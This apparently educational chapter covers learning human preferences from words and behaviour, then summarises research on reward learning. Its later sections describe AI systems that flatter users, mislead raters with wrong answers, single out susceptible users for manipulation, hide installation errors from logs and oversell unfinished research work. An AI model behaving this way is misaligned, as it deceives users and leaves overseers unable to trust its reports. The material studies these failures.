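Mara's lunches are hard to interpret even though she isn't trying to mislead anyone. It is even harder to learn what people want when they choose some of their words and actions to look better than they are. A study of gym members and a series of experiments with a coin show how hypocrisy differs from weakness of will.

### Gym members who pay for visits they don't make

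In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), the economists DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England over three years. Staff swiped a member's card at every visit, so the attendance records were unusually accurate. At two of the clubs, people could pay a flat fee of $70 to $85 a month or buy ten visits for $100. The flat fee saved money only for people who came at least seven to nine times a month.

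The 866 members who chose a monthly contract without a company subsidy visited an average of 4.4 times a month in their first six months, paying about $17 a visit. Eighty per cent of them would have saved money with ten-visit passes. Those who joined early in the study lost an average of $614 out of $1,423 over their whole membership. Monthly members were also slow to cancel, with an average of more than two full months between their last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187.

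People seem to choose the flat fee because they expect to go more often than they do. In a survey at a Californian shopping mall, health club users forecast an average of 9.5 visits for the next month, while the average in the club records was 4.2. The comparison is rough, because the survey covered only 48 people and none came from the three clubs. But DellaVigna and Malmendier also asked them what they would choose if they expected five visits a month, and 30 preferred the ten-visit pass. This suggests that people make the mistake when they forecast their visits, not when they choose a contract based on that forecast.

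Members might instead buy the contract to feel virtuous or impress their friends, which would be a case of hypocrisy. DellaVigna and Malmendier doubt this because a ten-visit pass also comes with a card to show to friends. An annual contract would also signal more commitment, so people who care about the signal should be especially likely to keep it. But monthly members were 17% more likely than annual members to stay enrolled beyond a year.

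Or members may know their own weakness and pay the flat fee to make themselves go, since each extra visit is then free. This could explain why they overpay, but not why they cancel so late. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that people who understood their own weakness would delay cancelling by less than two weeks on average. Pressure from sales staff could explain some of the findings, but the best explanation seems to be that people overestimate their future self-control, or how efficiently they will deal with chores such as cancelling.

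### Students who toss a coin and take the better task anyway

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied a different mismatch. *In a very different voice* (1997) describes three small studies in which 80 women students each divided two tasks between themselves and another participant. One task was dull, and the other offered a reward, which the philosopher Maureen Sie describes in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (2015) as a raffle ticket with a chance of winning $30. The students decided in private and would never meet the other participant.

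In the first study, nobody mentioned morality. Sixteen of the 20 students took the better task, and only one said afterwards that this was moral. In the second, the researchers suggested tossing a coin. Ten of the 20 students did, and nine of those ten took the better task. If all ten had followed a fair coin, the chance of nine or more getting the better task would have been about 1%, so some of them almost certainly ignored the result.

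According to Sie, students who didn't toss the coin also took the better task 90% of the time. Tossing the coin therefore made no difference to who got the reward, but it did affect how the students judged themselves. On a scale from 1 to 9, those who took the better task after a toss rated the morality of their choice at 7.1 on average, compared with 3.6 for those who never tossed.

In a later version, the researchers labelled the sides of the coin so that nobody could confuse them, and secretly watched. People who lost the toss but took the better task anyway rated themselves at 5.6, while those who took it without tossing the coin gave themselves 3.9. Batson, Thompson and Chen, in *Moral hypocrisy* (2002), also tested whether people had cheated because they weren't thinking about fairness, and found no support for that. Batson (2008), in *Moral masquerades*, concludes that people often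 aim to appear moral while avoiding, if they can, the sacrifices that being moral requires.

### Trusting words or deeds

In both cases, what people say doesn't match what they do. This table shows what a system would conclude and do if it trusted only one source of evidence. The statements are invented but fit the findings.

| What the system trusts | Gym member | Coin tosser |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | "I'm getting fit this year." The system concludes that she will go nine or ten times a month, and renews the flat-rate contract. | "I let the coin decide." The system concludes that she wants both people to have an equal chance, and assigns future tasks at random. |
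| Private statements | "I keep meaning to go, but I don't." The system concludes that she wants to exercise and finds it hard. It buys a ten-visit pass and arranges for a friend to go with her. | "It wasn't very moral, but I wanted the ticket." The system concludes that she wants the better task and a reputation for fairness, and helps her get both. |
| Behaviour | From her visits, the system concludes that she wants to exercise once a week, and stops reminding her. From her payments, it concludes that she values the membership, and keeps renewing it. | The system concludes that she wants the better task and likes to toss a coin first. It gives her the better task every time and supplies a coin. |

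The gym member's private statement leads to the most helpful result. A system should believe what she says about her aim and use her past visits to correct her forecast of how often she will go. DellaVigna and Malmendier warn against inferring too much from the purchase alone, because they would then have concluded that monthly members go at least twice a week.

The coin tosser's private statement and behaviour both describe her wishes fairly accurately, but acting on those wishes would be unfair to the other participant. The true objective covers what everyone concerned wants, so knowing one person's wishes isn't enough. Her public statement about what happened is false, but an honest coin toss is probably the arrangement both participants could accept.

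One way to tell the cases apart is to ask who gains from the mismatch. The gym member loses $614, while the coin tosser gains a raffle ticket at someone else's expense. This test only works if the system already has the information that a raffle ticket is worth having and that unused gym visits are a waste, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, it could not learn either from behaviour alone.

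People can also change their behavior when they know someone is using their words or actions as evidence. Sie reports another version of the coin experiment in which participants knew the other person would find out how they had divided the tasks. The share who used the coin rose from 50% to 80%, but the division of tasks stayed the same. If a system rewarded coin tosses as a sign of fairness, it would probably get more tosses without more fairness. A gym member who overestimates her future self-control has no comparable reason to change her behavior when a system starts counting her visits.

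How much a person exaggerates seems to depend on the circumstances, so a system may not be able to learn a fixed amount and subtract it. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, measured double standards by asking 150 Chinese students to judge similar misdeeds by themselves and by others. On average, the students were 0.50 points more lenient toward themselves. The difference was only 0.03 points among students who were memorising a complicated string of letters and numbers, and 1.01 among those who had just done a tiring attention task. These effects are extremely large for an experiment of this kind, so they need replication before anyone relies on their size.

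People's descriptions of their own morality may not help either. Dong, Kupfer and colleagues, in *Being good to look good*, found that among people who care a lot about their reputation, those who describe themselves as more moral may judge others more harshly relative to themselves.

### An alien who believes the wrong statements

The table assumes that private statements are more honest than public ones. Most people would agree, but in a thought experiment by Armstrong, an alien anthropologist visiting Earth starts with the opposite assumption. She notices that people talk differently depending on whether they are in public or in private, and whether they are emotional or calm. She concludes that they mean what they say in public under strong emotion, because that is roughly true of her own species.

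She finds plenty of evidence. People often praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they also go out of their way to serve them. Because their actions fit the praise better, she decides that the mockery is hypocritical, and perhaps a way for friends to bond. When she reads a calm essay about the authenticity of strong emotions, she concludes that the writer was in an insincere mood but, unusually, was telling the truth.

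Watching people for longer would not correct her. People mostly think hard about what they want when they are calm and alone or with a friend, and she disregards whatever they say then. Public speech contains many contradictions, but she has theories to explain them, and she thinks those in private speech are worse.

Suppose some people notice her mistake and take her aside to explain it calmly. She agrees with them, because she thinks polite agreement is the custom in calm conversations and that nobody takes it seriously. She saves her real opinions for emotional public occasions, as a courtesy to her hosts, so they may take a long time to find out that she hasn't changed her mind.

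They could then try an emotional speech in public. But other people would contradict them in equally emotional speeches, and their own would sound odd because they had planned it calmly. She would notice this and add to her theory the rule that public displays of emotion are not authentic when they express private, calm opinions. Armstrong points out that this rule is true, but learning it makes her misunderstanding harder to correct.

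Some readers of the story thought she should ignore what people say and watch how they use scarce resources, or try to trade with them. Armstrong replied that she might then conclude that people don't want to be rich, because they ignore many profitable opportunities that are obvious to her. To avoid this mistake, she would need to know which opportunities each person had noticed, remembered and been able to pursue, which again requires a detailed model of human error.

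Another reader suggested finding a fact that people have a motive to lie about, and checking whether their public or private statements are closer to the truth. This seems more promising. If employees praise an incompetent manager in public and complain accurately about him in private, private speech is the better source about managers. The alien would still have to assume that people who are honest about facts in a given setting are also honest there about what they want. That assumption is plausible, but observing facts cannot prove it.

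Armstrong leaves open the possibility that a few well-chosen assumptions and a lot of observation could solve the problem. Anthropologists do learn about unfamiliar cultures by living in them, but they already share most of their assumptions about minds with the people they study. He thinks an AI system may need stronger assumptions than we expect to infer human preferences from observation.

### Cases that nobody has thought about

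If people have a settled opinion of the powerful, the alien can be wrong about what it is. But Armstrong thinks people often have no settled preference at all. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he calls human values contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined. He considers the first three relatively easy to deal with, but not the last.

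Armstrong's example is a leader who wins an election and then starts to act in an authoritarian way. Most people believe they should resist tyranny, and also that they should put up with a bad elected government and vote it out. This leader fits both descriptions, so people can choose whichever principle suits them. Someone who supports the leader's party may well call the situation "democracy" when they would have called it "tyranny" if the other party were in power. Armstrong says there is so much room for hypocrisy because people have never considered this exact situation and so have no preference about it yet. The preference they form may depend on which facts they hear first.

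In such a case, there is no true preference beneath the hypocrisy for a learner to find. It might record that a person "really" favours democracy when their answer only reflects which description they heard first. Armstrong expects the problem to get worse as AI systems make stranger things possible. He imagines someone breeding a race of people who strongly want to be slaves but don't particularly enjoy it. Our objections to slavery mostly concern coercion and misery, so it is unclear how they apply here. He would welcome an enormously transformed future, but not one in which our moral categories no longer apply.

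The economist Robin Hanson suggests in *Homo Hypocritus* that people have such large brains mainly to bend rules hypocritically. Human foragers had norms against bragging, dominating others and forming factions within the group. If everyone had enforced these norms perfectly, being clever at politics would have brought little benefit. But norms expressed in words have many unclear cases, as *Homo Hypocritus Signals* notes, and someone clever enough to use them can show off and form alliances without openly breaking a rule. Hanson thinks we evolved to support the norms sincerely and consciously while evading them unconsciously.

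If so, in much of what they do, people pretend to do one thing while really doing another. *Why Pretend?* lists what an explanation of each case would have to account for, including why people want others to believe the pretence and why they are often unaware of it. This lack of awareness would be a particular problem for a system trying to learn what people want, because their private statements would be no more reliable than their public ones.

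Hanson's claim about evolution is hard to test. He supports it by noting that societies often have rules that are easy to bend, such as broad and complicated rules against incest. But the sophistication of human hypocrisy doesn't show that it is an adaptation, since people are also very good at using computers, which brains didn't evolve to do.

In *Hypocrisy*, the psychologist Robert Kurzban argues that the brain consists of specialised systems, with no single self behind both a person's words and their actions. One system may lead a person to condemn lying while another leads them to lie, so the mismatch doesn't require pretence. Hanson's account also predicts this mismatch, but it implies that a learner should look for the hidden aim. If Kurzban is right, there may be several aims and no reason to call one of them the real one.

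### Looking for preferences in internal models

Armstrong himself proposes looking for preferences inside the person. People imagine possible situations and judge some better than others. For example, someone going to the cinema might imagine going with a friend and going alone, and prefer going with the friend. Armstrong calls this a partial preference because it covers only a small part of the world and doesn't settle most other choices. He would treat such judgements as the basic pieces of what a person wants.

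This gives a definition of lying that applies both in public and in private: a person lies when they knowingly say something that contradicts their own mental model. A student is lying if she tells everyone that the coin decided but remembers that she lost the toss. A gym member who sincerely imagines herself exercising twice a week isn't lying, even if she never goes.

A system would need a way to identify these models, and Armstrong thinks the work can be largely empirical. If researchers believe that a pattern of brain activity represents a rabbit, they can check whether it predicts that a rabbit is nearby or that the person is about to talk about one. If a supposed pattern for hunger appears only when people are having sex, the researchers have misread it. He admits that they would use some of their own judgement in interpreting the patterns, but he doesn't think this would make the interpretation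 arbitrary, because people interpret one another in very similar ways.

The definition works less well for self-deception. If the student has persuaded herself that the toss was fair, her words agree with her internal model, so there is no lie to detect. Whether this happens is disputed. According to Sie, Batson's group found that the cheating disappeared when they hung a mirror in the room. This suggests that people could cheat comfortably only while they avoided comparing their behaviour with their standards.

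*Moral hypocrisy* (2014) reports three studies with 256 people and reaches a different conclusion. Participants were willing to let a coin decide how much money they got only if they could fudge the result, which suggests that they knew what they were doing. But people who deceive themselves also need a chance to fudge the result, so this evidence seems weaker than it first looks.

Even a complete list of partial preferences would contain conflicts. Someone may want to be thin and also want the piece of cake in front of them. By default, Armstrong counts both wishes, but he also counts *meta-preferences*, or preferences about one's own preferences. Many people want their long-term wishes to outweigh their short-term ones, and for them a system would give more weight to being thin. If Mara wishes she wanted cake less, the system has a reason to bring her fruit, one it could not get from her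 lunch choices alone.

Meta-preferences can conflict too, and Armstrong is wary of revising a person's preferences until they are all consistent. The easiest way to become consistent is to have very few preferences, so the process might throw away much of what the person values. He prefers a result that keeps some inconsistencies but stays close to the person's original preferences.

### When the professed standard is a real preference

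Much apparent hypocrisy may be evidence of what a person wants. One reader of Armstrong's story argued that most people would rather fit in than be rich, and *Moral hypocrisy* found that hypocrites tended to value conformity. If an employee praises the manager in order to belong, a system would be wrong to conclude that the employee admires the manager. But it shouldn't ignore the praise, which shows that the employee wants to be on good terms with colleagues. A system that tried to help by reporting the private jokes to the manager would make things much worse.

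Emotional speech is also hard to classify. People sometimes say things in anger that they don't mean, but others use the outburst to say what they have held back for years. Trusting calm, private speech is therefore probably a good default, but a learner would have to adjust it for each person.

The professed standard may also be a sincere aspiration. Sie argues that the coin experiments show how much people care about morality, since they would be unlikely to deceive themselves about a standard that meant nothing to them. She also doubts that the students did anything wrong. If two people helping a stranger pick up groceries see an expensive bracelet at the same moment, it would be awkward for one of them to grab it. But if one person arrives first and finds the bracelet alone, few would say that they owe later arrivals an equal chance. The student who divides the tasks is in some ways like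 the person who arrives first, and may have accepted the equal-chance rule only because the researchers suggested it.

If Sie is right about the rule, a system that enforced it would hold people to a standard they never really had. But if people sincerely aspire to be fair, a system that dismissed this as a pretence would withhold help they want. One way to find out is to offer to make cheating impossible, such as by tossing the coin for the person and announcing the result. Someone who wants to be fair but finds it difficult should welcome the offer, just as a gym member might welcome a friend who comes to collect her.

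The third study in *In a very different voice* came close to this test. The researchers offered to assign the tasks themselves, and students were significantly more likely to accept the assignment when it gave them the better task. Many participants in *Moral hypocrisy* likewise avoided a coin flip whose result they could not fudge. These results are evidence against sincere aspiration in many, but not all, of the participants. In the 2014 experiments, people who valued everyone's welfare more highly were more likely to act with integrity. The test would become less reliable once people knew about it, because accepting the offer would then be another way to look fair.

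## Reinforcement learning on clicks and approval

A news feed or a chatbot often gets its reward from a person's reaction, such as a click, a minute of watching or a thumbs-up. Companies can collect these reactions cheaply, even for tasks where nobody can write a rule for success. But the reactions reflect the biases and pretences described so far, and a system can also get better reactions by changing what people notice or believe.

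### When longer visits bring less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them, and the host, who wants the guest to be happy, refills the bowl. The guest may have hoped the host would take it away. Online platforms make the same mistake when they treat a long visit as a sign of a satisfied user.

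In their model, a user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos, and has a reflective side and an impulsive side. The reflective side gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The impulsive side reacts faster. With probability p, an item hooks it, and the user goes on to the next item without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. On average,

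length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the user wanted. The second covers the time after the user's reflective side wants to stop, when the user keeps giving up W and gets nothing in return. A user who expects a negative benefit does not visit.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the user wants ten items on average and gains half a point from each. This table shows what happens when the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else:

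| Moreishness p | Length of visit, in items | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0: the user quits | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform varies only p, visits are always longest at the point where the user gains nothing. A platform that measures only the length of visits would see steady progress until the user suddenly left. It also couldn't tell whether visits were longer because the content was better. If better content raised q to about 0.933, visits would also last 15 items, but the user would gain 7.5.

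Moreish content is often also more enjoyable, so engagement can be a good guide at first. Suppose v rises from 1.5 towards 2.5 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The user then benefits most, by about 9.7, from visits of about 12 items. The longest visits are about 24 items, and their benefit is again zero.

The platform in this model tries to make its users happy, with no regard for advertising revenue, and fails because it assumes their behaviour reveals their preferences. The model itself needs a normative assumption, that the reflective side's wishes are the ones that count. It also assumes that people forecast their visits correctly and quit once they stop benefiting. The gym members who paid for visits they didn't make were bad at forecasting and slow to cancel, so real users may well stay after they stop benefiting.

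### What Twitter's ranking showed people

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted to see. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. The users then answered questions about each of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

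The table shows the effect of Twitter's ranking compared with chronological order, in standard deviations. One standard deviation is roughly the typical spread of answers about the chronological tweets.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the tweet expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

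Experiments inside Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with this ranking than with the chronological order. But the tweets it selected were only slightly closer to what users said they wanted, and the political ones were further from it. The selected tweets were also more hostile to the other political side, and readers felt worse about that side after reading them. Milli and colleagues had expected users to feel happier and less angry, because happy users should come back. Users did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

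This fits the idea that an impulsive side keeps people reading, although the audit did not measure impulses directly. It covered a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps after up to three months, so the bad feelings may fade.

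A platform could instead rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing, from the roughly twenty tweets each user had seen, the ten that the user most wanted more of. This timeline contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it left out tweets attacking the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common as before. The twenty tweets may have included few civil ones from political opponents. Still, the result suggests that a platform could satisfy each user's considered wishes and leave politics more hostile than most people would like. People may also tell a researcher that they want less anger partly because it sounds better.

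### How developers turn ratings into a reward

Chatbots learn from reactions that are more deliberate than clicks. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this method to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which laid much of the groundwork for later chatbots. A typical version has four steps.

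1. Developers train a language model on demonstrations of good answers, so that it starts from reasonable behaviour.
2. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better of two.
3. Developers fit a reward model r that gives each answer a number. They assume noisy rationality, so the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). A lead of one point means that A should win about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.
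4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The last step usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the model that the developers started with. For an answer y to a prompt x, the quantity to maximise is

r(x, y) − λ × log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))

where π is the probability that the new model gives this answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has become a hundred times as likely and λ is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.46 points. Averaged over the new model's answers, the logarithm is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

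The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on answers typical of the original model. Its scores are less reliable for very different answers, which reinforcement learning could otherwise favor if they scored higher.

### Where true quality peaks

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers for a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

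The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

A simpler method, *best-of-n*, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its formula is

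R(d) = d(α − βd)

In both formulas, α measures how quickly true quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors count as optimisation continues. True quality peaks where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

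With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives these results:

| Distance d | Answers to choose from, n | True quality compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | +0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | +1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | +0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

With best-of-n, choosing from 150 answers works best, and choosing from 24 million is no better than taking the first answer. All the improvement is gone at twice the peak's distance from the original model. With reinforcement learning, it is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak.

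The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, though the proxies were hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. In this experiment, the penalty for drifting worked much like stopping early. It didn't improve gold scores at the same distance, but the researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

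Their example of how a bad proxy can go wrong is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy rated "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado that stirs up sharp debris, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. Most people would surely disagree with that rating, so the gold model is itself only a proxy for human judgement. The researchers point out that their curves leave out any gap between the labels and what people really want.

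A language model with 6 billion parameters also over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. This seems to conflict with the evidence from coding tests, where capable models found gaps that weaker ones presumably would have missed. The 2022 models may have been too weak to game a reward deliberately, and the researchers expected that their curves might stop working once models could do so.

Over-optimisation can happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons. The experiments used GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality.

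More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified setting the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once K is larger than about log M, the data no longer supports further optimisation. The square root of log M grows by only about 40% when M rises from 600 to 300,000. This formula fitted experiments over that range very well, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and much smaller proxies, though a plain log M fitted nearly as well in some of them. Aouad and colleagues had no human raters either.

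New comparisons may help more than extra comparisons of old answers, because people can rate the kinds of answers that the current model writes. If developers train in k rounds and collect new ratings for each, Gao and colleagues calculate that true quality rises by βd × log k, assuming that α and β stay the same. These gains can't continue for ever, and new ratings don't help if the raters favour the wrong answers.

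### Raters who prefer flattering answers

Raters favour agreement, among other things. *Sycophancy* usually means that an AI system seeks approval in ways people don't want, such as by praising bad work or giving up a correct answer when a user objects. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

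Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had used in training to find out whether human ratings were responsible. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model predicted the rater's choice from these descriptions with 71.3% accuracy. Agreeing with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthfulness.

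A second test used 266 common misconceptions. For each, the researchers compared a flattering answer, which endorsed the misconception, with answers that corrected it. To make the flattering answer as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the flattering answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

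Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder. The raters did not hold the mistaken belief themselves, so the flattery wasn't aimed at them, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. They seem to have chosen wrong answers mostly because they couldn't tell which answer was right. Their ratings may therefore partly reflect a lack of knowledge rather than vanity.

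Optimising for this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user and to repeat the user's mistakes. But picking the answer the reward model scored highest, out of up to 32, made some kinds of flattery less common. Some flattery was present before reinforcement learning began. Telling the reward model that the user wanted the truth led it to pick more truthful answers, so it had evidently learned something about truth that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect.

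In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised users excessively, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update after three days. In early May, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Its usual tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. The trial and the new reward both measured roughly whether users liked the answers, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that they liked them for the wrong reasons.

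Language models still flatter users. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models from five families at different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every version with further training did drop answers. When the user named an alternative, most of these further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training includes demonstrations as well as ratings, so this result doesn't show that ratings alone cause the behavior.

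Such results are hard to compare. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature, and no studies that checked whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Someone who changes their mind after an objection may be flattering the other person or just be open to correction.

### Answers that persuade without being right

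If raters can't tell which answer is right, training can make a model more persuasive instead of more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports this in question answering and programming. Models trained on a typical, imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators that their wrong answers were right, without becoming more accurate.

The researchers then repeated the training with a perfect reward, which counted an answer as good only if it was correct and a program as good only if it passed all its tests. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, the reward did not improve the model's explanations, so evaluators often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure. Wen and colleagues conclude that the imperfect reward had caused most of the misleading behaviour. The experiment shows that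 approval can fall as a system becomes more accurate, so a company that judged the system by approval might reject the more accurate version.

Training on approval from ordinary users is also risky because some users are easier to manipulate than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly.

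A calculation with invented numbers shows why training can reward manipulating only susceptible users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible. Honest answers get a thumbs-up from 80% of all users, while manipulative answers get one from every susceptible user but from only 20% of the others. A model that manipulates everyone gets an average approval of 21.6%, so training would discourage it. A model that manipulates only the susceptible users gets 80.4%, slightly more than the 80% it would get by always being honest. A company that watched only the average would probably never notice such a small change. The incentive exists whenever a system can recognise who will reward manipulation, though real users may be harder to tell apart than simulated ones, and a gain this small may be too weak for training to pick up.

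### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a careful, clever rater can judge only what is visible. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies what RLHF does when raters must guess at what they can't see. Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, explains the problem in Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* by recalling when his parents told him to clean the house and he wanted to play. He could sweep the dirt under the couch so the house looked cleaner than it was. Or he could carry his broom through the living room on every trip so his parents saw him working, even though this took longer and disturbed their TV watching.

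The paper calls the first strategy *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. Both definitions compare the trained system with an ideal one that does what people want. In deceptive inflation, the system gets a better rating by making raters overestimate its results more than the ideal system would. In overjustification, it does the task less well in order to correct raters who would otherwise have underestimated it. By the main theorem, a system that gets the best possible ratings but isn't the best possible system must be doing at least one of these.

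In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent installs software and leaves a log for a human to read. A failed installation writes an error message to the log, but the agent can add a command that discards such messages. Suppose, for simplicity, that the rater gives 1 point for success and 0 for failure, and suspects a hidden error in 20% of clean logs. A failure that leaves an error message gets 0 points, but a failure with a hidden message gets 0.8. Training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide its errors.

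A more suspicious rater reduces this reward, but also gives fewer points to honest successes that leave a clean log. The agent then has a reason to fill the log with proof that everything worked, even if the user would prefer a short log. Filan suggests that the extra detail may sometimes be worth having, because people trying to build better systems need to know what the current one is doing.

An agent can meet the definition of deceptive inflation without understanding what a rater believes. If hiding errors happens to bring better ratings, the agent can learn to do it through trial and error alone. The rater doesn't have to be irrational either. Even a rater who estimated the chance of a hidden error perfectly would have to give the same score to a successful installation and a well-hidden failure.

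### Overselling on tasks that are hard to check

The April 2026 Redwood Research post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes what this might look like in everyday work. Its author often gives AI agents large research tasks and reports that they oversell their results, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. In one project, Claude Opus 4.5 was supposed to reproduce a published paper and test some further ideas. It often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report, and these tended to be the tricky parts, where a failure would have been obvious if it had tried. But when asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted at once that it hadn't.

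According to the author, this happens mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard for a program to check. Adding a second AI system as a reviewer helped only partly, because a persuasive write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer too. Runs in which the AI cheated could even look better than runs in which it didn't, while achieving less.

The author suspects that the main cause is poor grading during reinforcement learning. If a grader can't tell whether an agent has done the difficult part of a task, an agent that skips it and writes a confident summary may score better than one that tries and visibly fails. This would be deceptive inflation, whether the grader was a person or another AI system. Nobody outside the company can check this explanation without knowing how the models were trained, and the author concedes that some of the problems may come from the models' lack of ability.

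The post is based mostly on one person's experience using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as agents on unusually hard tasks with little supervision. Opus 4.6 already seemed significantly better than 4.5 at finishing its work. The author thought it about 70% likely that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like these, but expected something similar to persist where even human experts disagree about what good work is. That is plausible, because companies notice unfinished software much sooner than they notice an argument that lacks substance, if they notice the argument at all.

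### What better raters would fix

These failures have different causes, so better raters would help with some and not with others. It matters in what way the raters are better. They could be fully rational but still see and know only what they do now, or they could also know every relevant fact. The following judgements are rough:

| Failure | Rational raters with today's information | Rational raters who know all the facts |
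|---|---|---|
| Visits longer than users want | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears |
| Manipulation of susceptible users | Mostly disappears | Disappears |
| Flattery and persuasive errors | Remain where raters can't check the facts | Mostly disappear |
| Hidden errors and overselling | Remain | Disappear |
| Political hostility in feeds | Partly remains, because some users want it | Partly remains |
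| Over-optimisation of a reward model | Remains | Remains |

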